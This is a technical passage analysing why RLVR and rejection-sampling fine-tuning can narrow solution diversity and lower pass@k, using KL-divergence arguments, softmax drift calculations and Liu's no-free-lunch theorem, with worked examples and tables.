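Suppose training has removed the third solution and left the other two in their old ratio, with probabilities of about 0.79 and 0.21. The forward KL is infinite because it contains the term 0.05 × log(0.05/0). The reverse KL to the filtered target is only −log 0.95, or about 0.051. The next table adds other models. Its last column uses the target for β = 0.1, because the reverse KL to the exact filtered target is infinite for any model that ever gives a wrong answer.

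| Model's answers to the example prompt | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the filtered target | 0 | 0.000 |
| Third solution reduced to 0.001 | 0.148 | 0.046 |
| Third solution gone | infinite | 0.051 |
| First solution only | infinite | 0.288 |
| All three in the right ratio, plus 10% wrong answers | 0.105 | 0.634 |

A language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the infinite values are limits. Once the third solution is rare, each further tenfold reduction adds about 0.115 to the forward KL, without bound, while the reverse KL levels off at 0.051. The forward KL has the opposite weakness, as the last row shows. Wrong answers raise it only modestly if the correct solutions are all present, whereas they raise the reverse KL sharply. For these reasons researchers call the forward KL "mass-covering" and the reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode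 is a peak of the distribution.

Dropping the third solution lowers J by β × 0.051. At β = 0.1, this equals the loss from a drop of about half a percentage point in accuracy on the prompt, and at β = 0.001, a drop of about 0.005 points. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 barely changes the target, but it makes the incentive to keep the third solution a hundred times weaker. Kruszewski and colleagues make the same point about the gradient, where the reward term dominates the term that protects diversity as β shrinks.

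All but one of the models in the table answer correctly every time, so dropping the third solution reduces solution diversity without reducing pass@k on this prompt. The forward KL is linked to coverage because it is always at least −log s, where s is the model's success rate on the prompt. If a model solves a training problem once in 1,000 attempts, its forward KL on that problem is at least 6.9, and if it never solves the problem, the forward KL is infinite. Average reward is much less sensitive, since a fall in success rate from 2% to zero on one problem lowers the reward on it by only 0.02.

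### When the direction of the KL matters

Both divergences are at their minimum only when the model equals the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with two small simulations. In the first, which fitted a single-peaked bell curve to a more complicated target, minimizing the reverse KL placed the curve over one part of the target, while minimizing the forward KL spread it across the whole target. In the second, which used a flexible model with a separate probability for every outcome, both divergences led to nearly the same distribution, and it matched the target. So RFT and RLVR can end up with different models only if something keeps at least one of them from reaching the target.

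Limited capacity is one possible obstacle to reaching the common target. Suppose the model cannot learn to carry out the third solution reliably. It finishes correctly only one time in four when it starts on that route, and it makes no mistakes elsewhere. Training can then only adjust how often the model starts on the route. The forward KL is lowest when it does so 5% of the time, which keeps the third solution at 1.25% of answers and adds 3.75% wrong ones. The reverse KL, with β = 0.1, is lowest when it does so about 0.07% of the time, which leaves the third solution at roughly one answer in 6,000, with almost no errors. The two methods now produce different models, and RFT's is more diverse but less accurate.

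A language model with billions of parameters can certainly store three probabilities for one prompt, but matching the target on all prompts together is difficult. A model that did so would never make a mistake on any problem its base model could sometimes solve, including problems outside the training set, and no real training run achieves this. Korbak and colleagues also warn that such targets may lie outside what a language model can represent. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the choice of divergence within a restricted family of models. They add that the divergences may lead training along different paths, and they leave open which explanation matters more.

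Finite sampling affects both methods, and it weakens the argument that RFT keeps more solutions. The infinite penalty for losing a solution applies only to solutions in the pool. If RFT drew eight answers to the example prompt, it would usually miss the third solution and train the model to stop producing it.

Training may also stop before either method comes near its target. In this case the theory predicts little difference at first. RFT's first gradient step follows

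(1/Z) E[v ∇ log π]

with answers from the base model. The gradient of the expected reward is E[v ∇ log π], with answers from the current model. At the start of training the current model is the base model, so on a single prompt the two steps point in exactly the same direction and differ only in size. (The KL penalty has no effect on this step, because its gradient is zero at the base model.) The methods separate as the model changes, since RLVR's samples change with it while RFT's pool stays fixed.

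### With no penalty, many models are optimal

The reverse-KL account of RLVR applies only when β is positive, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* states, so it doesn't cover many of the runs it is supposed to explain. Chaudhry set β to zero, Kruszewski and colleagues did so by default, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes this as a common choice for verifiable tasks.

For any positive β, the best model is unique, and it approaches the filtered target as β approaches 0. At β = 0, the objective depends only on the chance of a correct answer, so the filtered target is one of infinitely many best models. A model that always gives the third solution is another.

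Some papers go further and say that the objective itself drives the model towards a single answer. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* warns of collapse because pure reward maximisation encourages the model to put all its probability on the response with the highest reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to the expected-reward objective, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. But when every correct answer earns exactly 1, they all share the highest reward, so the objective doesn't favour one over another. Any pressure towards one correct answer must then come from how training increases the reward.

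An ideal step would not create that pressure either. Huang and colleagues show that the update that best increases reward under a KL penalty for moving away from the current model multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor. In the example, the three solutions would stay in the ratio 15 : 4 : 1 through any number of such steps. Real updates use a few noisy samples and adjust weights that many answers share, so the ratio can drift, and an objective with β = 0 has no term that would restore it.

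### Is the target itself too narrow?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on the direction of the KL and overlooked the target. In common settings, they say, the distribution that RL aims for is itself concentrated on a few answers, so even a perfect optimiser would give a model with little diversity. Their argument rests on the relative probability of two answers in the target for penalised reward maximisation:

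log [p_β(y₁) / p_β(y₂)] = log [π_base(y₁) / π_base(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β

where R is the reward, which need not be 0 or 1. If two answers are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one becomes e^100 times as likely, a factor of about 10^43. A slightly lower reward therefore removes an answer from the target for all practical purposes.

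Binary rewards avoid this problem because all correct answers score 1, so the last term of the formula vanishes. The problem could return if the reward included a small bonus for, say, shorter answers. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 would favour one correct answer over another by a factor of about 22,000.

When correct answers have equal rewards, the target's narrowness comes from the base model. For every β, the formula keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers at its base-model value, so the third solution in the example remains 15 times rarer than the first. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability, so this target is not multimodal by their definition.

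Changing the direction of the penalty does not help. With the penalty KL(π_base || π) in place of KL(π || π_base), the target becomes

β π_base(y | x) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Correct answers with equal rewards still get the same multiplier. In the example with β = 0.1, the three solutions get 0.707, 0.189 and 0.047, and wrong answers get 0.058. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO implementations may have estimated this penalty by accident. It also differs from RFT's forward KL to the filtered target, since it measures distance from the base model, wrong answers included, so one cannot assume that it has the same mass-covering behaviour.

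For binary rewards, the argument shows that the target does not promote rare solutions relative to common ones, but not that the target drops them, so it does not establish that the target causes RLVR's loss of coverage. In the example, the third solution rises from 2% of all answers to 5%, and "collapse" is a misleading word for this if the question is whether training preserves what the base model could already do. The argument is also not a reason to prefer RFT to RLVR, since single-round RFT has the same filtered target when duplicates are not removed. It is a good reason to change the target if the aim is a more even spread, and GX-Chen and colleagues do so by raising the rewards of rarer correct answers.

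### Pooled RFT gives hard problems little weight

The equivalence between RFT and the forward KL holds for one prompt at a time. RFT normally pools the correct answers from all prompts. With M samples per prompt, about M × Z(x) of them come from prompt x, so the total loss is approximately

M Σ Z(x) KL(p || π) + a constant

summed over prompts. Each prompt counts in proportion to the base model's success rate. Kruszewski and colleagues' derivation replaces the factor 1/Z(x) with a proportionality sign, which is harmless for a single prompt but hides this weighting across prompts.

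A prompt with a success rate of 0.4 therefore counts 40 times as much as one with a success rate of 0.01, so a poor fit on the harder prompt hardly affects the total loss, even if the forward KL there is large. With 192 samples per prompt, a cap of ten correct answers per prompt, as in Singh and colleagues' method, would reduce the ratio to about 5 to 1.

Plain reward maximisation starts with the same 40 : 1 weighting, because its first step matches that of pooled RFT. GRPO starts with a ratio of about 8 : 1, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, this is √(Z(1 − Z)), or about 0.49 for the easier prompt and 0.10 for the harder one. In this respect, uncapped RFT is more likely than GRPO to neglect the problems that the base model seldom solves.

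*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that MetaMathQA, a public dataset with GPT-3.5 solutions to the MATH training problems, had no new solution for 51.1% of the problems at the highest difficulty level. That level had the most problems in the original training set but only 10.5% of the generated solutions.

Tong and colleagues corrected the imbalance by varying the number of samples per problem. Their Uniform method samples each problem until it has 40 correct answers. Prop2Diff sets the target number of correct answers in proportion to the problem's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest problems. Both methods cap the number of attempts, so some problems still don't reach their target. Models trained on these datasets, each with about 590,000 examples, were more accurate across six benchmarks than models trained on an ordinary pool of the same size. But the solutions came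 from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and the main experiments used them to train other models. The result supports rebalancing as a way to raise accuracy, but it doesn't show how much coverage a model would keep when trained on its own answers.

*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar scheme, with 2, 10 and then 100 attempts per problem as sampling narrows to the harder ones.

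Using the same number of correct answers for each prompt removes the factor Z(x), so the loss becomes an unweighted average of the forward KL over the prompts in the pool. A problem with no correct answer in the pool still contributes nothing to the loss, and coverage at large k depends heavily on such problems. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, 192 samples contain no correct answer 68% of the time, although the base model would solve the problem within 1,000 attempts 86% of the time.

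## How refreshing the samples changes filtered fine-tuning

The forward-KL argument for RFT holds only while the samples come from the base model. When the samples come fresh from the current model, as in per-step RFT, training on the accepted ones is equivalent, on average, to the plain policy gradient, which has no term that returns the model to its original mix of solutions. Iterated RFT is between these two cases because it keeps its data for a whole round before replacing it.

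### What fresh samples take away

Let J be the current model's success rate on a prompt, and let π⁺ be the current model with its wrong answers removed, so that π⁺(y | x) = π(y | x) v(y, x) / J. Huang and colleagues split the forward KL from the filtered target p into two parts:

KL(p || π) = KL(p || π⁺) − log J

The −log J part falls as the model answers correctly more often, whichever solutions it uses. The KL(p || π⁺) part depends on how the model divides its correct answers among different solutions, so only this part discourages the model from dropping rare ones.

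When the current model supplies the data, π⁺ replaces p, and the protective part becomes KL(π⁺ || π⁺). This is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. The update may still shift the division a little, but the next batch comes from the shifted model, so the protective part is zero again and does not reverse the shift. Single-round RFT also starts with a zero gradient here, but its data stays the same, so the gradient opposes any later shift away from the base model's division.

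The remaining part of the gradient only raises accuracy. Since π ∇ log π = ∇π, the expected update from training on accepted answers is

E[v ∇ log π] = Σ v ∇π = ∇J

with the expectation over answers from the current model. This is the gradient of the expected reward, and the basic policy-gradient method that follows it is known as REINFORCE.

The match is exact only if every gradient step uses new samples. Xiong and colleagues point out that RAFT becomes off-policy when it takes several steps on one batch. Their variant, RAFT++, corrects for this by weighting each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time, and it clips the result as PPO does. RAFT++ raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 52.3% to 56.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 25.9% to 27.6% for a smaller Llama model. The correction without clipping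 did worse than plain RAFT.

### How the averaging divides effort between prompts

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms each raise an increasing function of the success rate J. The function depends on how the algorithm averages its samples. Summing over all accepted answers in a batch, as RAFT does, raises J itself. Averaging over each prompt's accepted answers separately divides the gradient by J, which gives ∇J / J, the gradient of log J.

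That result is exact if the model keeps answering until it has a set number of correct answers. With a fixed number of attempts, some prompts get no correct answer and drop out. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, prove that averaging over the accepted answers among N attempts then increases

pass@1 + pass@2 / 2 + pass@3 / 3 + … + pass@N / N

so a training method that looks only at correct answers can directly raise the measure that RLVR is accused of lowering. The next table gives the weight that each method puts on the gradient of the success rate, for prompts that the model solves 1%, 40% and 99% of the time.

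| Averaging of fresh samples | What it increases | Weight at 1% | At 40% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all accepted answers | success rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average per prompt, 16 attempts | the pass@k sum up to k = 16 | 14.9 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Average per prompt, no limit on attempts | log of the success rate | 100 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | roughly the arcsine of the square root of the success rate | 3.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

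GRPO weights prompts that the model almost always solves as heavily as those it almost never solves. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this contributes to the loss of pass@k when a dataset contains many easy problems, but they leave the analysis to later work.

Tajwar and colleagues' method, MaxRL, uses the per-prompt average. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem and 1,000 steps. In seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, MaxRL raised pass@k above that of both the base model and the GRPO model. In a second experiment, they trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs. GRPO greatly reduced pass@k, while MaxRL kept it above the base model's for much of the run. Drawing fresh samples therefore does not have to reduce coverage. However, MaxRL is not quite RFT, because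 it also subtracts the average reward and so makes incorrect answers less likely. Tajwar and colleagues did not compare it with fine-tuning on a fixed set of samples.

Davis and Recht note that, for a single prompt, maximizing any increasing function of the success rate is the same problem. The gradients of these functions also point in the same direction and differ only in magnitude, so none of the functions prevents a common solution to the prompt from displacing a rare one.

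### What failures add

Incorrect answers make less difference to the expected update than one might think. The average of ∇ log π over the model's own answers is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. Subtracting a constant b from every mark therefore leaves the expected update unchanged:

E[(v − b) ∇ log π] = ∇J

The average update is the same for any choice of the baseline b. With b = 0, only correct answers contribute, while b = 0.5 also gives incorrect answers a negative weight. Training on correct answers alone already makes incorrect ones less likely, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1. A well-chosen b mainly makes the updates less noisy.

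Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, reach a similar conclusion by simplifying GRPO. They drop the KL penalty, assume that no token's probability moves outside the clipping range, and note that all tokens in an answer share one advantage. The objective then becomes a weighted sum in which correct answers count positively and incorrect ones negatively, which they describe as filtered iterative fine-tuning. They also compare GRPO with two simpler methods that sample from the current model. One trains only on correct answers, which makes it a form of per-step RFT, and the other raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of incorrect ones with equal weight. Their tests included Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

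| Model and test | Correct only | Correct and incorrect | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 51.7% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 44.0% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 75.0% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 53.6% | 65.9% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 82.0% | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.9% | 54.9% | 56.0% |

Samineni and colleagues call the performance of GRPO and the version trained on both correct and incorrect answers comparable, which is fair for most of their results. Training on correct answers only is usually close to GRPO too, but it trails by 18 points on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Methods with the same expected update direction can evidently reach different accuracies, because real runs take noisy steps, weight prompts differently and drop some groups. These results measure only accuracy,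 so they don't show whether the methods keep the same coverage.

The equivalence also leaves out answer length. The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so it reinforces each token more strongly in a short correct answer than in a long one. Samineni and colleagues argue that this favors shorter correct answers, but in their Countdown runs, correct answers from GRPO grew slightly longer.

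### Why the commoner solution gains

The policy gradient does not preserve the balance between correct solutions, and a very simple model is enough to show this. Give every complete answer a its own adjustable score z_a, and let its probability be e^(z_a) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all answers. This is a softmax, the function that language models apply to single tokens. The gradient of the success rate is then

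∂J / ∂z_a = π_a (v_a − J)

so a step with learning rate η raises a correct answer's score by η π_a (1 − J) and lowers a wrong answer's score by η π_a J. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their scores. For two correct solutions, one step therefore changes it by

Δ log (π₁ / π₂) = η (π₁ − π₂)(1 − J)

This is positive whenever solution 1 is more common than solution 2 and the model still makes mistakes. In the running example, the solutions with probabilities 0.30 and 0.08 start at a ratio of 3.75, and the success rate is 0.40. A step of size 1 adds 0.22 × 0.60 = 0.132 to the log ratio, raising the ratio to about 4.28. The more common solution appears 3.75 times as often in the samples, so training reinforces it 3.75 times as often.

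*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses the same kind of softmax, with one score for each kind of solution, and shows that if one correct solution starts out ahead of all the others, its probability tends to 1. The reward does not require this, because any model that gives only correct answers is a stationary point of the RLVR objective (the gradient there is zero), as Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. The factor 1 − J in the formula likewise stops the drift once every answer is correct. How much diversity the model loses therefore depends on how far the ratios move before it stops making mistakes.

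With very small steps, the difference e^(−z₁) − e^(−z₂) stays constant for any two correct solutions, so we can calculate the whole path. The result depends heavily on the wrong answers.

| Example prompt | First solution | Second | Third | Chance of the third in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 40% correct | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 73% |
| 90% correct, starting from a single wrong answer | 0.808 | 0.076 | 0.016 | 64% |
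| 90% correct, starting from very many rare wrong answers | 0.879 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 20% |
| 90% correct, ratios unchanged | 0.675 | 0.180 | 0.045 | 95% |

When one wrong answer is common, its score falls quickly, so accuracy can rise without much change among the correct solutions. If the wrong answers are all rare, each one's score barely changes, and nearly all the improvement has to come from raising the scores of correct solutions, mainly the most common ones.

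The last row uses the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, whereas the ordinary gradient measures it by how much the scores change. In this softmax, the natural gradient raises the scores of all correct solutions by the same amount, so their ratios stay fixed, as they do under the ideal KL-limited update that Huang and colleagues describe. Ordinary gradient steps cause the drift, and a method could in principle maximise the same reward without it.

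Fine-tuning on a fixed filtered set behaves differently. If training averages over each prompt's accepted answers, then with either fixed or fresh data, a solution's score changes in proportion to its share of the training data minus its current probability. The shares stay the same in a fixed set, but fresh data takes them from the current model. Suppose the model has reached the third row of the table above, where the wrong answers were all rare. The next step would change the scores as follows.

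| Solution | Current probability | Push from the base model's filtered answers | Push from fresh filtered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.879 | −0.129 | +0.098 |
| Second | 0.018 | +0.182 | +0.002 |
| Third | 0.004 | +0.046 | +0.0004 |

Training on fixed data lowers the probability of the first solution, which had risen too far, and raises the other two back up, while training on fresh data continues to favour the first. The ratios still change during training on fixed data, because the first step has the same direction as the policy gradient and so widens the gap between common and rare solutions. The gap closes again only if training continues long enough.

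This calculation treats each solution as a single unit with its own score. A real answer is hundreds of tokens long, and any exact wording is so improbable that π₁ − π₂ is practically zero. The drift therefore matters only if training on one wording of a solution also makes its other wordings more likely. That is plausible because a language model uses the same weights for all of them, but it also uses those weights for different solutions. Training on a common solution might make a rare one more likely if they share steps, or less likely if they start differently. The optimiser also complicates the calculation. Xiong and colleagues, for example, used AdamW, which rescales the update to each weight and so follows neither the ordinary nor the natural gradient exactly. The formula identifies a tendency but doesn't predict the size of the effect in a language model.

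### Why repeated rounds can lose solutions

In theory, iterated RFT should change nothing after its first round. If the fine-tuned model matches the filtered target exactly, all its answers are correct, so a yes-or-no verifier removes none of them and the next round's data has the same distribution as the last. Any narrowing or further gain in accuracy in later rounds must therefore come from imperfect fitting, the sampling settings or the limited number of samples. When accuracy does improve, it is usually because the first round left mistakes to remove.

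Fitting errors carry over from one round to the next. Suppose the first round should have left the three solutions with shares of 75%, 20% and 5%, but the model ended up with 80%, 17% and 3%. The next round samples from that model, so the actual shares become its target. Returning to the base model's weights before each fine-tuning run, as Singh and colleagues do, does not correct the error, because the data still comes from the latest model.

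Sampling settings can steadily reduce diversity even if the model fits its training samples perfectly. If a temperature of 0.7 acts on whole answers, it raises each answer's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results. The third solution's share then falls from 5% to 1.8% after one round, 0.4% after two and 0.04% after three. Real samplers apply the temperature token by token, so the figures would differ.

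Truncated sampling can remove a solution all at once. Top-p sampling, a common form, keeps the smallest set of most likely next tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level. If the three solutions begin with different tokens that have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, a level of 0.9 keeps the first two tokens and discards the third, so the third solution never appears in the training data, however many samples the model draws.

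Even at temperature 1 without truncation, a rare solution can be missing from the data because the number of samples is limited. If the third solution on the example prompt makes up 5% of correct answers, the chance that 32 accepted answers all miss it is 0.95^32, or about 19%. If each new model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its data, the chance that the solution is gone by the end of the second round is about 35%. With 64 answers per prompt, as in Chaudhry's iterated runs, the base model would get about 26 right on this prompt, and the first round's data would lack the third solution about 27% of the time.

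Solution diversity falls on average even though no solution is at a disadvantage. One way to measure it is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers use different solutions,

D = 1 − Σ q²

where q runs over the solutions' shares of the correct answers. In the example, D is 0.395. Drawing n accepted answers and reproducing their frequencies multiplies D by 1 − 1/n on average. With n = 32, each round loses about 3% of the remaining diversity, and half of it is gone after about 22 rounds. The third solution's average share remains 5% throughout, because it gains by chance as often as it loses. But a share that reaches zero stays there, and the shares that drift upwards belong to ever fewer solutions. The same formula describes genetic drift in a small population.

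A language model would probably lose solutions more slowly than this. It does not reproduce the exact frequencies of 32 answers, and it may keep some probability on a solution missing from one prompt's data, especially if the same method is needed for other prompts. The data has a 19% chance of lacking the solution, but the model may be much less likely to lose it.

Per-step RFT draws far more batches but changes the weights only slightly after each one. Huang and colleagues show that the noise in such small steps can still accumulate. Expected entropy falls at every step, even if the average change to the weights is zero, under a condition on how entropy curves along the update. They tested this by giving every answer a reward of 1, right or wrong, so that the reward favoured no answer over another. The entropy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base still fell gradually over two epochs on GSM8K. It also fell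 on average when every answer got a reward of −1, although many individual steps then raised it. The experiments used a single random seed and measured entropy rather than solution diversity.

In their RL runs, subtracting a baseline slowed the fall in entropy, and the final training reward was similar. This gives some reason to expect per-step RFT to lose more solution diversity than GRPO. On prompts that the model always solves, the expected update is zero under both methods. GRPO skips these prompts, but per-step RFT still trains on whichever correct answers it drew, so it can keep losing rare solutions.

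## Why gains on some problems can cost others

A model can lose a rare solution without losing coverage if it still solves the problem another way. In the softmax example, the third solution became rarer while the success rate on the prompt rose from 40% to 90%. Coverage falls only when the success rate on a whole problem drops to nearly zero. Training that raises the average success rate can still cause such a drop on particular problems, mainly because the model uses the same weights for every problem.

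### The hardest problems decide pass@k at large k

For N problems, where p_i is the success rate on problem i,

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

At k = 256, a problem with a success rate of 0.1 contributes almost 1 to the sum, one with 0.01 contributes 0.92, and one with 0.0001 contributes 0.025. Raising a success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore adds nothing measurable to pass@256, while lowering one from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the expected number of solved problems by about 0.9. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the general rule that, at large k, the share of problems still unsolved depends only on how many have success rates close to zero. If the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), the unsolved share shrinks like k^(−α).

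For k of 2 or more, 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave function of p, so it flattens as p rises. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is never more than its value at the average input. For a given pass@1, pass@k is therefore highest when every problem has the same success rate, and moving two success rates apart by equal amounts lowers it. If a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, its average pass@64 is 0.96. If the rates move to 9.9% and 0.1%, average pass@1 is still 0.05, but average pass@64 falls to 0.53.

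In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the crossing curves of Yue and colleagues to RLVR polarising success rates, pushing some towards 100% and lowering others. Because RLVR also raises the mean success rate, pass@k falls only where the effect of this spread outweighs that gain. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't explain why the success rates polarise. Wang and colleagues suggest that maximising average reward allows a model to get worse at a few skills if it improves at many. They ran 100 steps of GRPO on single operations in four invented algebraic systems. The models improved at most operations, but the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some they had already mastered, while the Qwen models largely avoided this.

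### Losses need shared weights or noisy samples

If every problem had its own policy, training would not lower the success rate on any problem under exact gradient flow, which assumes infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. In the softmax model, each problem's success rate J rises at a rate equal to the sum of its squared partial derivatives, which is never negative. Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that the rate becomes J(1 − J) with the natural gradient. Rare solutions could still disappear, but pass@k could not fall on any problem. A drop in pass@k must therefore come from shared weights, random samples or steps that are too large.

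Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate one effect of random samples. Suppose a rare set of correct answers has probability r and the total success rate is J. A group of N answers produces a GRPO gradient but contains none of the rare answers with probability

(1 − r)^N − (J − r)^N − (1 − J)^N

For the third solution in the running example, with r = 0.02 and J = 0.40, the probability that a group reinforces other solutions without including this one is 46% for groups of two, 83% for groups of eight and 52% for groups of 32. The probability is highest for groups of intermediate size, which are common in practice, because small groups often give no gradient and large ones usually include the rare solution.

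That calculation concerns diversity within one problem. But Plyusov and colleagues also trained on mazes that each had only one correct path, and pass@k could still fall. One correct path can't displace another in such a maze, so the model must have become less likely to solve some mazes.

Training a model on one problem can make it worse at others. *ReSI-Math* (2026), which trained models on one problem after another, gives a small example. Retraining a model on an earlier problem raised its successes on that problem from 11 of 16 to 16 of 16, but cut its successes on a related family of problems from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64.

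*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) measured this interference during GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. As training continued, updates increasingly lowered the probability of the base model's correct answers to problems outside the batch. When this probability fell more between two checkpoints, pass@128 also tended to fall more. The measure tracks the exact text of those answers, so some of the drop may come from the model wording its correct answers differently.

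They also found a case where the shared behaviour is easy to identify. Qwen2.5-Math models solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems at first, and it gradually replaced code. On Minerva, however, code had been more accurate, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

If updates on easy problems cause much of the interference, weakening those updates should help. Plyusov and colleagues multiplied each group's advantages by a power of its failure rate, which makes updates smaller on problems the model usually solves. With groups of eight, this raised the average pass@256 of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. The result is consistent with the overtraining experiments of Suqin Yuan and colleagues.

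### A model in which every gain has a price

Liu turns the idea of shared behaviour into a theorem. The model has a fixed set of solution strategies and uses them in the same proportions on every problem. Strategy j solves problem x with a fixed probability q_xj, so the success rate on the problem is p_x = Σ w_j q_xj, where w_j is the share of attempts that use strategy j. Training changes only the shares:

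new w_j ∝ old w_j × exp(t f_j)

where f_j is the strategy's average success rate over all problems and t is the amount of training. This update is exact for the natural gradient and, in Liu's simulations, close to what GRPO does.

The main assumption is exclusive specialisation, which means that every strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Since the strategies' shares add up to one, raising one share lowers another. Every gain in pass@1 therefore lowers the success rate on at least one problem that only the shrinking strategy can solve.

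An example with two strategies and three problems shows how training can improve results on some problems and worsen them on others. The base model uses strategy A in 60% of attempts and strategy B in 40%. Training raises A's share to 99%, leaving 1% for B.

| | A's success rate | B's success rate | Base model | Trained model | pass@64, base → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.540 | 0.891 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
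| Problem 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.280 | 0.397 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Problem 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.93 → 0.06 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.287 | 0.430 | 0.98 → 0.69 |

The trained model leads with up to four attempts per problem, and the base model leads from five on.

Under Liu's test, there is no free gain exactly when some set of positive weights on the problems makes all strategies equally good. In the example, counting problem 3 twelve times and the others once gives A a score of 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and B a score of 0.1 + 12 × 0.1 = 1.3. Every mixture of A and B then also scores 1.3, so improving on one problem always lowers the score on another.

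Liu proves that the pass@k curves must cross under a further condition, called fine coverage. The problems with the lowest base success rate must be solvable only by strategies whose average success is below the base model's pass@1. Here B meets this requirement, since it averages 0.07 and the base model's pass@1 is 0.287. Such strategies always lose share, so the lowest success rate falls further, and that rate determines which model has the higher pass@k when k is large enough. Without the condition, a loss on one problem need not make the curves cross, because it may occur on a problem that remains easy enough to solve. In Liu's simulations, the curves crossed in all 400 cases with the condition and in none of the 400 without it.

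The extra condition matters less when training is long. Under exact exclusive specialisation, every strategy except the best eventually loses almost all of its share. Success rates on the problems that depend on those strategies then fall below the base model's lowest success rate, so the curves cross even without the extra condition.

Stopping training early or limiting how far success rates may fall on individual problems gives an intermediate result. If problem 3 must keep at least half of its base success rate, the best mixture uses B for 20% of attempts, giving a pass@1 of 0.36 and a pass@64 of 0.91. If no problem's success rate may fall, no gain is possible under exclusive specialisation.

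### When the price disappears

Liu shows, using a counterexample with three problems and three strategies, that it is not enough for each strategy to be the best on some problem.

| | First strategy | Second strategy | Third strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Problem 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A model that uses the first strategy for 60% of attempts and the second for 40% solves the three problems 96%, 94% and 50% of the time. Switching entirely to the third strategy gives 96%, 96% and 100%. Average pass@1 rises by 17 points, and no problem's solve rate falls, because the third strategy is nearly as good as each specialized strategy on the problem it suits best.

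Nobody has shown which case is closer to a real language model. Exact exclusivity is unlikely, since a model using an unsuitable method still succeeds occasionally. Liu also proves a version of the no-free-lunch result that allows small success rates instead of zeros, but the proof that the curves must cross does not carry over. That proof needs fine coverage, which fails if the best strategy has any chance of solving the hardest problem, and Liu's appendix assumes that every strategy has some chance on every problem.

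Even a small chance of solving a problem also limits how far its success rate can fall. If strategy A solved problem 3 just 0.5% of the time, the success rate on that problem could never fall below 0.5%. That would still be far below the base model's 4.3%. At least one of 64 attempts would succeed only 27% of the time, but at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed 99% of the time.

### Problems whose rare successes go unsampled

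Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, reports that the losses occur on what he calls boundary problems. The base model solves each of these in less than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so its success rate per attempt is between about 0.2% and 10%. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer.

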